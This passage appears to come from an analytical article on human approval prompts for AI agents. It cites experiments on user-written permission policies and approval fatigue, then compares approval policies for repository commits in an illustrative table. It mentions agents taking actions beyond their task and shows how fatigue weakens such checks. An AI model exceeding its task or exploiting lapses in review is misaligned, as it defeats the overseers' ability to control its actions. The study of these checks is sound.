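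Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), members of one group wrote their own rules about what an agent could do without asking. They answered about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for people who had to decide on every action. But when a prompt showed an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. They didn't reliably save time either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, in which fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

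### One hundred commits

Hossen's counts from 20 repositories allow a rough comparison of three policies. The figures below are scaled to 100 commits and assume a careful review takes ten minutes. They are only illustrative, because a payroll system's rates could be very different.

| What needs approval | Approvals | Relevant changes missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the one named file | 4.7 | 5.6 | 47 minutes |
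| Changes to the derived set | 10.3 | none, if the set is complete | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Every commit | 100 | none | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A change is relevant here if it touches any file the run reads. The derived set requires about ten approvals, roughly twice as many as the narrow rule. If harmful changes are spread over the files in the same way as other changes, the maintainer sees only 45% of them under the narrow rule. The maintainer therefore catches more with the derived set, unless the extra approvals cut the chance of spotting a problem by more than half. In Anthropic's experiment, that chance fell by about 70%, but that was after 50 or more prompts in one session. Ten merges over several weeks should be much less tiring.

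Requiring approval for every commit can catch more harmful changes than the derived set only if the set is incomplete. Suppose the set misses one relevant change in five. Reviewing everything would then catch more only if a maintainer reading 100 commits were more than 80% as likely to spot a problem as one reading just the eight or so that touch the set. About 90 of the 100 commits would have nothing to do with the protected behaviour, so that level of attention would be hard to sustain.
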